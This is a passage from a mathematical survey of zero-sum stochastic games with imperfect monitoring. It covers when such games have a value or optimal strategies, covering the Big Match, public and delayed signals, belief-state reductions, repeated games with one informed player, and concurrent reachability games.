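The minmax is still 1/2. The minimiser guarantees it by tossing a coin at every stage, and he cannot do better. For any strategy of his, let βₙ be the probability that he plays Left at stage n if the maximiser has not yet stopped. If some βₙ is at least 1/2, the maximiser can stop at that stage and receive 1 for ever with probability βₙ. If every βₙ is below 1/2, the maximiser can continue for ever, and his expected reward is above 1/2 at every stage. The maximiser has to know the minimiser's strategy to choose between these replies, and he cannot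 discover it during the game.

In *Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2002) study all games with finitely many states and actions in which the players see the state but receive only signals about each other's actions. They prove that the maxmin for long games always exists in a strong sense. For every ε > 0, the maximiser has a single strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least the maxmin minus ε in all sufficiently long games. The minimiser has a reply to each of the maximiser's strategies that holds the average to at most the maxmin plus ε in all sufficiently long games. The minmax exists in the same sense but may differ from the maxmin.

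The maxmin does not depend on what the minimiser sees. In the Big Match, for example, the minimiser's reply of Right followed by Left uses no information about the maximiser's actions. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the maxmin by crediting the maximiser only with the lowest reward consistent with what his signals are likely to reveal. In the Big Match without signals, the maximiser learns about the minimiser's play only by stopping. If he stops with a probability per stage much larger than the discount weight λ, a minimiser who plays Right leaves him with 0 before he has collected much. If he stops less often, he learns too little and is credited with almost nothing for each stage before he stops. His calculated payoff tends to 0 in both cases.

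### No common history

The maximiser has to know the outcome of each stage to turn a winning strategy in Martin's auxiliary game into a strategy for the real game, because he uses that outcome to look up the proposer's next proposal and then solves the corresponding one-stage game.

In the Big Match without signals, the maximiser does not know whether the last outcome was "continue, Left" or "continue, Right". The two outcomes may lead to different one-stage games in which he should stop with different probabilities, but he must use the same probability after both. He also cannot average over the two outcomes, because their probabilities depend on the minimiser's strategy.

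Even short delays cause this problem. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* points out that Martin's proof requires moments at which both players know the whole history and know that they both know it. If one player learns the other's actions two stages late, such a moment may never occur after the start. The known conditions that restore a value either make the history public or ensure that the players eventually learn enough about it.

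### Public signals

Suppose both players receive the same signal after each stage, and it includes both actions but not necessarily the state. Gimbert and colleagues prove that such a game has a value for every bounded Borel payoff.

Their proof relies on the fact that the players' beliefs about the hidden states do not depend on their strategies. The probability of a history h is C(h) × S(h) × T(h), where the factors come from chance, the maximiser and the minimiser. Let w be the public part of h. Both players act only on w, so S(h) and T(h) are the same for every history with public part w. They cancel when we condition on w, which leaves

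P(h given w) = C(h)/β(w),

where β(w) is the sum of C over all histories with public part w.

For example, suppose both players watch tosses of the hidden coin from earlier, which lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. After two heads, C is 1/2 × 4/9 = 4/18 if the coin favours heads and 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 if it favours tails. The coin therefore favours heads with probability 4/5, and the next toss lands heads with probability 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5. These numbers are the same whatever strategies the players use.

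We define a game whose states are the public histories. After actions i and j at history w, the game moves to (w, i, j, s) with probability β(w, i, j, s)/β(w). Both players see the state, so the theorem for observed games applies once we have a payoff that depends only on the public record. We get one by averaging the original payoff over the hidden states, given the infinite record.

Defining this average takes care because a conditional probability given an infinite record is unique only up to sets of records of probability 0, and these sets can vary with the players' strategies. Gimbert and colleagues need one version that works for all pairs of strategies. They start with the ratio C(h)/β(w) for finite records and let the record grow. For any pair of strategies, these probabilities form a martingale, so they converge with probability 1. The limits for hidden histories of each length together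 define a probability distribution over infinite hidden histories. When the payoff is averaged over this distribution, every pair of strategies has the same expected payoff in both games. The two games also have the same strategies, so they have the same value, the same nearly optimal strategies and the same optimal strategies, if any exist.

Averaging preserves the Borel property but can destroy continuity. For example, suppose the payoff is 1 if the hidden coin favours heads and 0 if it favours tails. This payoff is continuous in the original game because the first stage determines it. In the game of public records, the payoff is 1 if the frequency of heads tends to 2/3 and 0 if it tends to 1/3. It is not continuous there, because two records with these different limits can agree for any finite number of tosses. To prove that an optimal strategy exists, we may therefore have to apply the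 limit argument to the original game rather than the reduced one.

### Learning the opponent's actions late

A game can also have a value if the players learn each other's actions only after a delay. *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* considers players who take turns choosing from a finite set and never forget what they have learned. Each player must eventually be able to tell any two different plays apart. The delay can depend on the history, and a player may learn part of an action before the rest. Every such game with a Borel winning condition has a value.

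An endurance contest illustrates the condition. Each player can leave only once. The maximiser wins if he leaves after the minimiser, or if he leaves and the minimiser never does, and he loses otherwise.

| Who learns the opponent's moves | Maxmin | Minmax |
|---|---|---|
| both, after a delay | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 1 |
| only the maximiser | 1/2 | 1 |

If the minimiser learns that the maximiser has left, however late, the minimiser always wins by staying until then and leaving afterwards. If neither player learns anything, each can outwait any randomised strategy of the other, as in Shmaya's game. If only the maximiser sees the opponent's moves, he can leave at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise copy the minimiser. He then wins half the time, whether or not the minimiser ever leaves. But if the maximiser also knows the minimiser's strategy, he can wait until the minimiser is very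 unlikely to leave later, and then leave himself.

The proof first uses compactness to show that, for each stage m, there is a later stage k(m) by which the opponent is certain to know the action of stage m, whatever has happened. It then defines a new game in which, at stage m, a player does not act but announces how he would randomise after each thing he might have seen. Chance draws the action according to this announcement at stage k(m) and shows it to both players. The new game has no private information, so it has a value by the stochastic version of Martin's theorem. (That theorem requires finitely many possible announcements, so the proof rounds the probabilities, with small errors.)

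Announcing a strategy does not weaken its guarantee, because the guarantee already holds against an opponent who knows the strategy. The value of the new game therefore lies between the maxmin and the minmax of the original, up to rounding errors. If the winning condition is closed, the maxmin and minmax are equal whatever the signals, by the argument for semicontinuous payoffs. Any other Borel condition can be replaced by a suitable closed subset with little change to the value of the new game, so the maximiser can guarantee nearly this value in the original game too. The same argument for the minimiser shows that the original game has a value.

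### Noisy signals

Signals may be noisy as well as late. Suppose the maximiser chooses left or right once, and the minimiser then watches an infinite sequence of coin tosses. The n-th toss lands heads with probability 1/2 + αₙ after left and 1/2 − αₙ after right. If every αₙ is 0.1, the long-run frequency of heads reveals the choice. If αₙ tends to 0 and is always below 1/2, the whole sequence reveals the choice with certainty exactly when the sum of the αₙ² is infinite. This sum is infinite for αₙ = 1/(3√n) but finite for αₙ = 1/(3n).

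This example comes from Arieli and Levy (2015). *Determinacy of Games with Stochastic Eventual Perfect Monitoring* studies which noisy signals guarantee a value. Its condition is that whenever some set of plays has probability 1 under one pair of strategies and 0 under another, each player's signals must also distinguish the two pairs with certainty. Under this condition, every game with a Borel winning condition has a value. Each player also becomes almost certain of each past action, almost certain that his opponent is almost certain of it, and so on up to any fixed number of levels. This may never hold for all levels at once, so a value does not require past actions to become common knowledge.

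Signals that distinguish any two individual plays are not enough. In the counterexample, the players hold an endurance contest in which the maximiser also points an arrow up or down at each turn. After n turns, there are 4ⁿ possible records of his choices. The minimiser receives a list of these records in which the true one is marked and each false one is marked independently with probability α.

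Any particular false play loses its mark at some turn with probability 1, so the minimiser can use the lists to distinguish it from the true play. But the number of possible records quadruples at each turn, and if α is close to 1, many false plays keep their marks forever. If the maximiser chooses his arrows by tossing a coin, the lists look almost the same whether he leaves at a late turn or never. The minimiser learns so little from them that the minmax is close to 1.

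The maxmin is at most 1/2, since the minimiser can ignore the lists. Arieli and Levy give 0 for the contest without lists, but the copying strategy guarantees 1/2 when the maximiser sees the minimiser's moves. The gap exists with either figure. Arieli and Levy left open whether their theorem extends from winning conditions to general bounded Borel payoffs.

### Beliefs as states

With public signals, a state that contains the whole history is often larger than necessary. Ziliotto (2016), in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, describes a more compact reduction for discounted games and games with a fixed number of stages. Let p be the players' common belief about the hidden state. After actions i and j and a public signal s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

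p′(k) = P(next state k and signal s, given p, i, j)/P(signal s, given p, i, j).

Treating p as a visible state gives a game with the same value, and optimal strategies in either game give optimal strategies in the other. With a discounted payoff, each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on p. A general Borel payoff may depend on details of the past that p does not contain, so the theorem for public signals uses whole histories.

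With private signals, a player also has beliefs about his opponent's beliefs, about the opponent's beliefs about his own, and so on. *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* recalls a construction by Mertens, Sorin and Zamir that uses these infinite hierarchies of beliefs as the states of a new game. In the new game, both players observe the state and the actions, and the discounted and finite-horizon values are the same as in the original game. But in the original game a player does not see what his opponent believes, so he cannot simply follow a strategy that depends on the new state.

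In *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Kartik and Nayyar (2019) base their reduction on the information the players share. At each stage, each player in their "virtual" game chooses a rule that assigns a mixed action to each piece of private information he might have. Solving this game backwards from the last stage gives an upper bound on the maxmin and a lower bound on the minmax of the original game. If the original game has a value, the method finds it. If one player knows the state and everything the other knows, the value exists, and the method also finds an optimal strategy for this better-informed player. Under this strategy, his mixed action depends on his private information and on the belief derived from the shared information.

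### Keeping the value but losing the strategy

Many programs that solve games with private information assume that the players announce their strategies as they go. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example in which two partners want to choose the same side of a coin. The first partner chooses heads with probability p, and the second chooses without seeing the first's choice. The second partner's best chance of success is the larger of p and 1 − p, which he can calculate only if he knows p, and he learns p from the announcement. Since partners have the same interests, optimal non-random strategies in the game with announcements are also optimal in the original game.

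Announcements between opponents can produce useless strategies. Suppose the maximiser receives 1 if two coins match and 0 otherwise, and announces his probability p of heads before the minimiser chooses. The minimiser can then hold the payoff to the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the maximiser's best announcement is 1/2. The value is 1/2, as in the game without the announcement.

After this announcement, every choice of the minimiser gives 1/2, so always showing heads is a best reply. This is optimal play in the game with announcements, as long as he would reply correctly to any other announcement. The original game has no announcement, and a minimiser who always shows heads there loses 1 to a maximiser who does the same. Sokota and colleagues show that strategies recovered in this way can be as bad as any strategy in the original game. In the game with announcements, the player who moves later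 can play carelessly because the earlier player cannot exploit this without announcing it.

They fix this by adding a small term to the payoff that rewards each player for randomising. After an announcement of 1/2, the minimiser's only best reply is then also to randomise equally. In general, if the modified payoff gives a unique equilibrium from every position, the equilibrium of the game with announcements corresponds to that of the original game with the same modified payoff. Making the extra term small enough brings the resulting strategies as close to optimal as we like. These games have a fixed number of stages, so a limit of such strategies as the term tends to 0 is optimal for the original payoff.

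Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, set a stricter standard. They call a reduction lossless if it preserves the expected payoff of every pair of strategies, matches the equilibria of the two games, and neither adds nor removes information that matters to the players. They object that reductions with announcements do not in general guarantee the value or the equilibria. With a fixed number of stages, perfect recall and an unmodified payoff, however, these reductions do preserve the value, because an optimal strategy guarantees the same payoff even if the player announces it, but the equilibria may still not match.

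Their 2026 method builds on a lossless reduction they published in 2025. The states of the reduced game include the joint probabilities of the hidden state and both players' private histories. A move in this game is a rule that assigns a mixed action to every private history, and the set of such rules grows exponentially with the number of stages. At each step of the calculation, the 2026 method first fixes a rule for the maximiser, then finds the minimiser's best reply separately at each of the minimiser's private histories. This replaces one exponentially large problem with linear programs of polynomial size. The players still move simultaneously in the actual game. The method uses one kind of summary to calculate values and another to recover strategies, because the information needed for the first may not be enough for the second.

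### Values of long games and the value of the endless game

All these solvers work with finite horizons, so we cannot always infer the value of the infinite-horizon game from their results. That value may not exist even if the values of longer and longer finite games converge. Shmaya's game is symmetric between the players, so its value is 0 for every fixed number of stages and every discount factor. But when the payoff is the long-run average, its maxmin is −1/2 and its minmax is 1/2.

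In the N-stage Big Match, the maximiser can stop with probability 1/(n + 1) when n stages remain. This guarantees an average of 1/2 even if he can't see the minimiser's actions. Every finite version of the Big Match without signals therefore has value 1/2, and both players have optimal strategies. As N grows, the maximiser's probability of stopping at any fixed stage tends to 0. In the limit he never stops, which guarantees a long-run average of 0, and no other strategy guarantees a higher one.

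Conversely, a game can have a value when the payoff is the limsup of the average reward even though its discounted values do not converge as the players become more patient. Ziliotto constructs such a game with public signals, seven states and two actions per player. Its value exists by the theorem for public signals.

Play moves between a low phase with reward 0, which the maximiser controls, and a high phase with reward 1, which the minimiser controls. Each player wants to leave the phase he controls, but a hidden state may trap him there forever when he tries. If he waits, public signals reduce this risk. After n good signals in a row, the maximiser's risk is 2⁻ⁿ. Each signal is good with probability 1/2, and a bad one makes him start again, so getting n good signals in a row takes about 2ⁿ⁺¹ stages on average. The minimiser's risk falls only with every second good signal, so it can be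 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, but not 1/2 or 1/8.

The players face the same trade-off between risk and delay as in the earlier game with compact action sets, although there the actions themselves set the risks. For small λ, the best risk is about √(2λ). If λ = 2⁻¹⁷, this is 1/256, which both players can choose, and the value is close to 1/2. If λ = 2⁻¹⁹, it is 1/512, which only the maximiser can choose. The minimiser must choose 1/256 or 1/1024, and his combined loss from risk and delay is then 1.25 times what it would be at the best risk, so the value is close to 5/9. As λ tends to 0, the value oscillates between about 1/2 and about 5/9.

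This example disproved two conjectures by Jean-François Mertens. One was that the finite-horizon and discounted values of every such game converge to a common limit. The other was that a player who knows everything his opponent knows can guarantee this limit in long games.

Ziliotto then restricts the available risks further, to powers of 2⁻ʳ for the maximiser and powers of 2⁻²ʳ for the minimiser. For r = 5, the discounted values keep returning close to both 1/2 and 0.94. If r is large enough, the discounted value changes so slowly with λ that the N-stage values follow it and also fail to converge.

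Under mild conditions, *A Tauberian theorem* proves that the discounted values converge uniformly over all initial states exactly when the N-stage values do, and that the two limits are then equal. Convergence from a single initial state does not guarantee equal limits, since the same paper gives a game with public signals and finitely many states and actions in which both kinds of value converge from one known initial state, but to different limits.

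## Special structure that gives optimal strategies without continuity

If the players see the state and take turns, a single pair of strategies is optimal in the discounted game for every sufficiently small λ, where λ is the weight of the first stage, and also for the long-run average. The long-run average is not continuous, so the proof relies instead on each player having only finitely many strategies worth considering. If the players cannot see the state, the discounted values may oscillate forever as λ tends to 0.

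### One player at a time

Suppose there are finitely many visible states and actions, and only one player has a choice in each state. For a fixed λ, both players have optimal stationary strategies, obtained by playing optimally in the one-stage game at each state. These strategies can be pure, since only one player chooses in each state and his best single action does as well as any lottery.

Each player has only finitely many pure stationary strategies, so the argument used earlier for a single player also works for pairs of strategies. Below some λ₀, the ranking of the pairs' discounted payoffs no longer changes, so a pair that is optimal for one λ below λ₀ is optimal for all of them. *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) calls such strategies Blackwell optimal and credits this result to Liggett and Lippman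 (1969).

The maximiser's strategy σ in such a pair is also optimal for the long-run average. Against σ, the minimiser faces a one-player problem, and some pure stationary strategy τ minimises the long-run average. The discounted payoff of σ and τ is at least the discounted value for every small λ, and it tends to their long-run average as λ tends to 0. So σ guarantees at least the limit of the discounted values. By symmetry, the minimiser's strategy guarantees that the average is at most this limit.

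In this case a limit of optimal discounted strategies can itself be optimal, because every strategy in the sequence can be the same. In the Big Match, the maximiser's optimal probability of stopping is λ/(1 + λ), which changes with λ, and its limit of 0 is not optimal for any λ. The maximiser needs to randomise only because the players choose simultaneously. If the minimiser chose first and the maximiser saw the choice, the maximiser could stop on Left, continue on Right and receive 1 at every stage. If the maximiser chose first, the minimiser could answer "stop" with Right and "continue" with Left, and the maximiser would always receive 0. In each version, the same pure strategies are optimal for every λ.

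How small λ has to be depends on the game. Suppose a player can either receive 1 at every stage, or receive nothing for ten stages and 2 at every stage after that. Waiting is better if 2(1 − λ)¹⁰ is above 1, so the discount factor 1 − λ has to exceed about 0.933. For games without chance moves, with n states and whole-number rewards of size at most W, Gaubert and colleagues prove that a discount factor above

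1 − 1/(24W × C(2n, n))

is always enough, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of 2n. The example has 11 states and W = 2, so the bound is 1 − 1/33,860,736. To find strategies that are optimal for the long-run average, we can replace C(2n, n) by C(2n, 3), which gives 1 − 1/73,920. These bounds cover every game of that size, so they can be far from the true threshold of a particular game. They matter for computation because the standard algorithms need a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/λ.

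### Restarting a nearly optimal strategy

Changing finitely many stages at the beginning of a play does not affect its long-run average payoff or whether it visits a target infinitely often. Gimbert and Horn (2008) call winning conditions with this property tail conditions. In *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions*, they prove that both players have optimal strategies in every perfect-information game with a tail condition and finitely many states and actions.

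Limits of strategies are of little use for tail conditions, even if every strategy in the sequence is optimal. Suppose a player works or rests at each stage and wins if he works infinitely often. Resting for n stages and then working forever is optimal for every n, but the limit of these strategies is to rest forever, which loses. Gimbert and Horn instead take one nearly optimal strategy and modify it to make it optimal.

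The first step is to remove every move by the maximiser to a state of lower value and every move by the minimiser to a state of higher value. Removing these moves one at a time does not change any values, because the opponent can punish such a move by switching to a nearly optimal strategy from the new state. In the remaining game, only chance can change the value of the current state, and it leaves the expected value constant.

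Let m be the smallest positive value of any state, and let σ be a strategy that comes within m/4 of the value from every state. After some histories, the rest of σ may be poor, in the sense that its guarantee is at least m/2 below the value of the current state. Let D be the probability that this ever happens. The minimiser can wait for it to happen and then switch to a nearly best reply. Starting from a state of value v, the maximiser then wins with probability at most

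(v − Dm/2) + (1 − D),

up to an arbitrarily small error. The first term is for plays on which σ becomes poor, and the second is for all the others. Since σ guarantees at least v − m/4, D is at most (1 + m/4)/(1 + m/2), which is less than 1.

The repaired strategy forgets the past and restarts σ whenever the rest of σ guarantees too little. Forgetting does no harm because a finite beginning of the play does not affect who wins. After each restart, the probability of another is at most the same fixed number below 1, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many restarts. After the last one, the maximiser's guarantee stays at least m/2 while the current state has positive value.

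By Lévy's zero–one law, the probability of winning, given the history so far, tends to 0 on almost every play that the maximiser loses. The value of the state must then also tend to 0. But the expected value of the state is always v and no value exceeds 1, so the value tends to 0 with probability at most 1 − v. The maximiser therefore wins with probability at least v.

For example, suppose the player who has to work infinitely often sees a roll of a die before each choice. Under σ, he rests forever if the first roll is a six and works forever otherwise, so he wins with probability 5/6. After a six, σ guarantees 0 while the value is still 1, so under the repaired strategy he restarts σ and treats the next roll as the first. With probability 1, he eventually rolls something other than a six and works forever from then on.

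The result does not extend to all winning conditions. Suppose a player chooses when to stop. If he stops after n stages, he wins unless the next n tosses of a fair coin all land tails. If he never stops, he loses. The game needs only a few states, but he has no optimal strategy, because his chance of winning is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and he could always increase it by waiting longer. This is not a tail condition, because who wins depends on how long he waited.

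With simultaneous moves, the proof fails at the first step, because whether an action is a mistake can depend on what the opponent does at the same time. In hide-or-run, running lowers the value from 1 to 0 if the thrower throws. But if we remove running, the runner can only hide, and the value of the game falls to 0. Restarting doesn't help either, because a runner who runs with probability ε in every round has a guarantee of 1 − ε for as long as the game goes on, so he never has a reason to restart. He loses when he is hit, and no later strategy can undo that.

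Infinitely many states cause a similar problem. In the one-player game that pays 1 − 1/n for stopping at stage n, stopping at any stage pays less than the value of the game. Removing the option to stop at a single stage doesn't change the value, but if the option is removed at every stage, the player can only wait.

### One informed player

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced repeated games with incomplete information in the 1960s. In their simplest model, chance picks one of several payoff matrices, and only the maximiser learns which. The players then play that matrix game repeatedly, seeing each other's actions but not the rewards. A strategy is optimal if, for every ε > 0, its average payoff is within ε of the value or better in all sufficiently long games.

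Suppose the two matrices are equally likely:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 in game A, 0 in game B | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 in game A, 1 in game B |

If the maximiser always plays Top in game A and Bottom in game B, he reveals which game is being played. The minimiser can then play Right in game A and Left in game B, and the average reward tends to 0. If the maximiser ignores his information, the game is equivalent to one with the average matrix, where the reward is 1/2 for Top against Left and for Bottom against Right, and 0 otherwise. He guarantees 1/4 by tossing a coin at every stage to choose between Top and Bottom.

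He cannot do better in the long run. Let p be the probability that the minimiser assigns to game A, given the maximiser's strategy and his actions so far. The average matrix for belief p has value u(p) = p(1 − p). To earn more than this at some stage, the maximiser has to act differently in the two games, and his actions then move the belief. In this example, the extra reward is at most half the expected size of that movement. The belief is a martingale that starts at 1/2 and stays between 0 and 1, so the expected squares of its movements add up to at most 1/4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average movement over N stages is at most 1/(2√N), so the value of the N-stage game is at most

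1/4 + 1/(4√N).

For N = 1 this is 1/2, which the maximiser can get by using his information once. For N = 10,000 it is 0.2525.

In other games, the maximiser should reveal part of what he knows. Suppose again that two games are equally likely, with these rewards:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, game A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom, game A | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Top, game B | 0 | 4 | −2 |
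| Bottom, game B | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the maximiser ignores his information, the minimiser can hold the average payoff to 0 by playing Right. If the maximiser reveals it, the minimiser can hold the payoff to 0 by playing Middle in game A and Left in game B. But the maximiser can guarantee an expected payoff of 1 by choosing once, at random, whether to play Top forever or Bottom forever, with probability 3/4 of Top in game A and 1/4 in game B. On seeing Top, the minimiser thinks that game A has probability 3/4. The expected payoff is then 3 from Left and 1 from Middle or Right. The calculation for Bottom is symmetric.

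Aumann and Maschler proved that the value is always cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is at least u everywhere. As in this example, the maximiser plays optimally by using one lottery to move the minimiser's belief to suitable points, and then repeating an optimal mixed action of the average game at the resulting belief. The expected reward is at least cav u(p) at every stage, so the strategy is exactly optimal and the proof does not take a limit of strategies.

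The minimiser needs a more complex strategy. In the first example, an informed maximiser gets 1/2 per stage against any fixed mixed action. Renault, in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, recalls a better method. The minimiser plays an optimal strategy for the N-stage game, then ignores everything that has happened and starts again. The average payoff in each block is at most the N-stage value, because the maximiser can use his memory of earlier blocks only as a source of randomness. If the minimiser plays blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, the average payoff falls to the limit of the N-stage values, so this strategy is optimal.

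Renault extends the model to a state that follows a Markov chain the players do not control. If chance picks game A or game B afresh at every stage in the first example, the maximiser can use his information every time without revealing anything about later stages, and the value rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Renault proves that the value exists for every finite chain and that the minimiser has an optimal strategy, but leaves open whether the maximiser always has one.

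### Changing the weights of the stages

Aumann and Maschler's informed player guarantees cav u(p) at every stage, so he guarantees it under any weighting of the stages. But he may do better when the early stages have more weight, as the one-stage value of 1/2 shows. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) studies strategies that remain nearly optimal when the weights change slightly. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and never increase from one stage to the next.

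A game has robust optimal strategies if, for every ε > 0, each player has a single strategy that is ε-optimal for all weightings within some small distance of each other, and the payoff when both players use these strategies varies by at most ε. Neyman proves that every stochastic game with finitely many visible states and actions has robust optimal strategies. The proof relies on these games having a uniform value. Aumann and Maschler's games also have a uniform value, but Neyman states this theorem for games in which both players see the state.

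Neyman also shows that we can choose an ε-optimal strategy for each weighting so that nearby weightings get nearby strategies. The distance between two strategies here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of pure plans. Unlike history-by-history convergence, closeness in this sense guarantees that every event in the endless game has almost the same probability under both strategies, against any opponent.

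The discounted weightings get closer together as λ tends to 0, so the chosen strategies converge in total variation, and their limit is still nearly optimal for every small λ. In the Big Match, for example, the maximiser can use Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy with the same large N for all small λ, giving up exact optimality in each discounted game to get a nearly optimal limit. "Optimal" in Neyman's term therefore always means optimal to within ε, and in the Big Match no choice of strategies can remove this error.

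### Winning with probability 1

For reachability with private signals, Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2018), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, ask who can win with certainty, instead of what the value is. They prove that in every game with finitely many states, signals and actions, exactly one of these holds:

- the maximiser has a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 against every opponent;
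- the minimiser has a strategy that avoids the target on every possible play;
- each player has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every opponent.

In the proof, a player's belief is just the set of states that are possible given his signals, so there are finitely many beliefs. To find the beliefs from which the minimiser can always avoid the target states, we list all sets of states that contain no target state. We then delete a set if, whatever action the minimiser takes, some signal could leave him with a belief that is not on the list, and repeat until nothing changes. From any set that remains, he can keep his belief on the list forever. From any other set, a maximiser who picks all his actions with equal probability reaches a target state with positive probability within a bounded number of stages.

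To win with probability 1, the maximiser has to avoid every belief that includes a state from which the minimiser can avoid the target forever. This rules out some of the maximiser's actions, which may allow the minimiser to win with positive probability from further beliefs, so the maximiser has to avoid those too. If his initial belief is not one he has to avoid, he picks with equal probability among the actions that remain. There are then a number N and a c > 0 such that, whatever has happened so far, he reaches the target within the next N stages with probability at least c. He misses it in k successive blocks of N stages with probability at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Because N and c are fixed, the decisive step cannot be postponed forever.

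The first case is stronger than having value 1. The game with the hidden coin has value 1, but it belongs to the third case because any declaration about the coin may be wrong. The classification depends on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. The game would therefore stay in the third case if both kinds of coin were fair, although the tosses would then be uninformative and the value would be only 1/2.

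Bertrand and colleagues warn that a strategy that wins with positive probability need not guarantee any fixed positive probability, because the opponent may be able to make the probability arbitrarily small. In these reachability games, only the minimiser can have a strategy that wins with positive probability but none that guarantees a fixed positive probability. The value cannot be 0 in the third case, because the minimiser's optimal strategy would then avoid the target with probability 1, which is the second case. But the value can be 1. In hide-or-run, a thrower with a hyperoptimal strategy always has some chance of winning, though the runner can make it as small as he likes.

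An algorithm can decide in exponential time whether the minimiser can stay safe, and in doubly exponential time whether the maximiser can win with probability 1. A later version of the work, *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, also covers the goal of visiting a target infinitely often. If the maximiser cannot achieve this with probability 1, the minimiser can prevent it with positive probability.

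### Tables that always allow an optimal strategy

When the players see everything but move simultaneously, one can look at a single stage to find why an optimal strategy may not exist. In each state, the players' actions select an entry of a table, which determines where the game goes next. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* identifies exactly which tables can occur in a finite reachability game without ever preventing the maximiser from having an optimal strategy.

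The test uses games with a single undecided state. We label some of the table's outcomes "play again". Each of the others ends the game, and the maximiser then wins with some fixed probability. The table passes if the maximiser has an optimal strategy for every such labelling. The table of hide-or-run fails because one labelling gives hide-or-run, where the maximiser has no optimal strategy. A table with two rows, two columns and four different outcomes also fails, because we can label its outcomes to give the same game.

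The table for matching coins passes the test, and its only outcomes are match and mismatch. If the maximiser wins with probability 0.6 after a match and the players play again after a mismatch, he can toss his coin each time. He is then sure to match eventually, so he wins with probability 0.6, which is the value. The other labellings are just as easy.

If every table in a finite reachability game passes, the maximiser has an optimal stationary strategy. To see why, suppose that from some states of positive value he could not both play optimally in the one-stage game and make progress towards the target. Among these states, consider those with the highest value, and treat every outcome that keeps the play among them as "play again". Because every table passes, he then has an optimal mixed action that makes progress from at least one of them, which is a contradiction. An algorithm can decide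 whether a table passes, because the condition is a statement about polynomial inequalities in real numbers.

Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, study a stricter condition. A table is determined if, however we mark each outcome as a win for one player or the other, one of them has an action that guarantees a win. Tables with a single row or column are determined, and so is a table whose first row reads x, x and whose second row reads y, z. In the latter, the maximiser either takes x or lets the minimiser choose between y and z, so the game is equivalent to one where they take turns. Matching coins is not determined.

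If every table is determined and there are no chance moves, then for any Borel winning condition one of the players has a pure winning strategy. If there are chance moves but every table is still determined, the game is equivalent to a turn-based one, so Gimbert and Horn's theorem applies to tail conditions.

### Simplifying an optimal strategy

Even if some tables fail the test, the maximiser may have an optimal strategy in a particular game. *Simplifying optimal strategies in limsup and liminf stochastic games* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth, 2018) shows that if he has one, he also has a stationary one, provided the payoff is the upper limit of the stage rewards rather than of their averages. With rewards of 0 and 1, for example, this payoff means that he wins if he receives 1 infinitely often.

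Flesch and colleagues construct the stationary strategy from the values alone. In each state, the maximiser chooses an optimal mixed action of the one-stage game that gives positive probability to as many actions as possible. They call this strategy maximally mixed and prove that it is optimal whenever any optimal strategy exists.

Let x be a maximally mixed strategy and π an optimal one. The minimiser has a stationary best reply y to x, and the play eventually enters a set of states that it visits again and again. These states all have the same value, and in them y never lets the maximiser raise the expected value. Now let π play against y from one of these states. To be optimal, π has to use an optimal mixed action of the one-stage game after every history that can occur. Because x is maximally mixed, it also plays every action that π plays, so x collects infinitely often every reward that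 π collects. So x earns at least as much there as π, which earns at least the value. Before the play enters this set, x keeps the expected value from falling, so x is optimal from every state.

The mixing prevents the kind of loss that occurs in limits. Suppose the maximiser wins if he matches the minimiser's coin infinitely often. Showing heads with probability 1/n at every stage is optimal for every n ≥ 2, but the limit strategy never shows heads, so it loses to a minimiser who always shows heads. A maximally mixed strategy avoids this loss because it uses both sides of the coin.

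In the game where the maximiser waits or tests, whether a stationary strategy can be optimal depends on how the payoff is defined. For the long-run average, Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze found an optimal strategy that tests ever more rarely, but no stationary one, because testing at a constant rate permanently lowers the average. If the payoff is the upper limit of the rewards, occasional zeros don't lower it, and testing with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal.

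When no optimal strategy exists, the construction can produce a strategy that guarantees only 0. In the Big Match, the value rises from 1/2 to 1 if the payoff is the upper limit of the rewards. To guarantee 1 − ε, the maximiser can stop with probability ε/2ᵏ⁺¹ when the minimiser has played Right k times. The total probability of stopping on Right is then at most ε. If the minimiser plays Right infinitely often, the maximiser collects 1 infinitely often or stops on Left, unless the maximiser stops on Right. If the minimiser plays Right only finitely often, k stops growing and the maximiser is sure to stop eventually. But the only maximally mixed strategy is never to stop, which earns 0 against a minimiser who always plays Left.

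For the lower limit of the rewards, Flesch and colleagues prove a weaker result. If the maximiser has a strategy that is optimal after every history, he has one that depends only on the current state, the previous state and the previous actions. They left open whether it is enough to assume a strategy that is optimal from the start of the game. An example in Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2023), *Sub-game optimal strategies in concurrent games with prefix-independent objectives*, shows that it is not. In this example, the maximiser wins if he visits certain states only finitely often, unless the game ends with a fixed payoff. This is a lower-limit payoff. He has an optimal strategy, but it needs infinite memory, and no strategy is optimal after every history.

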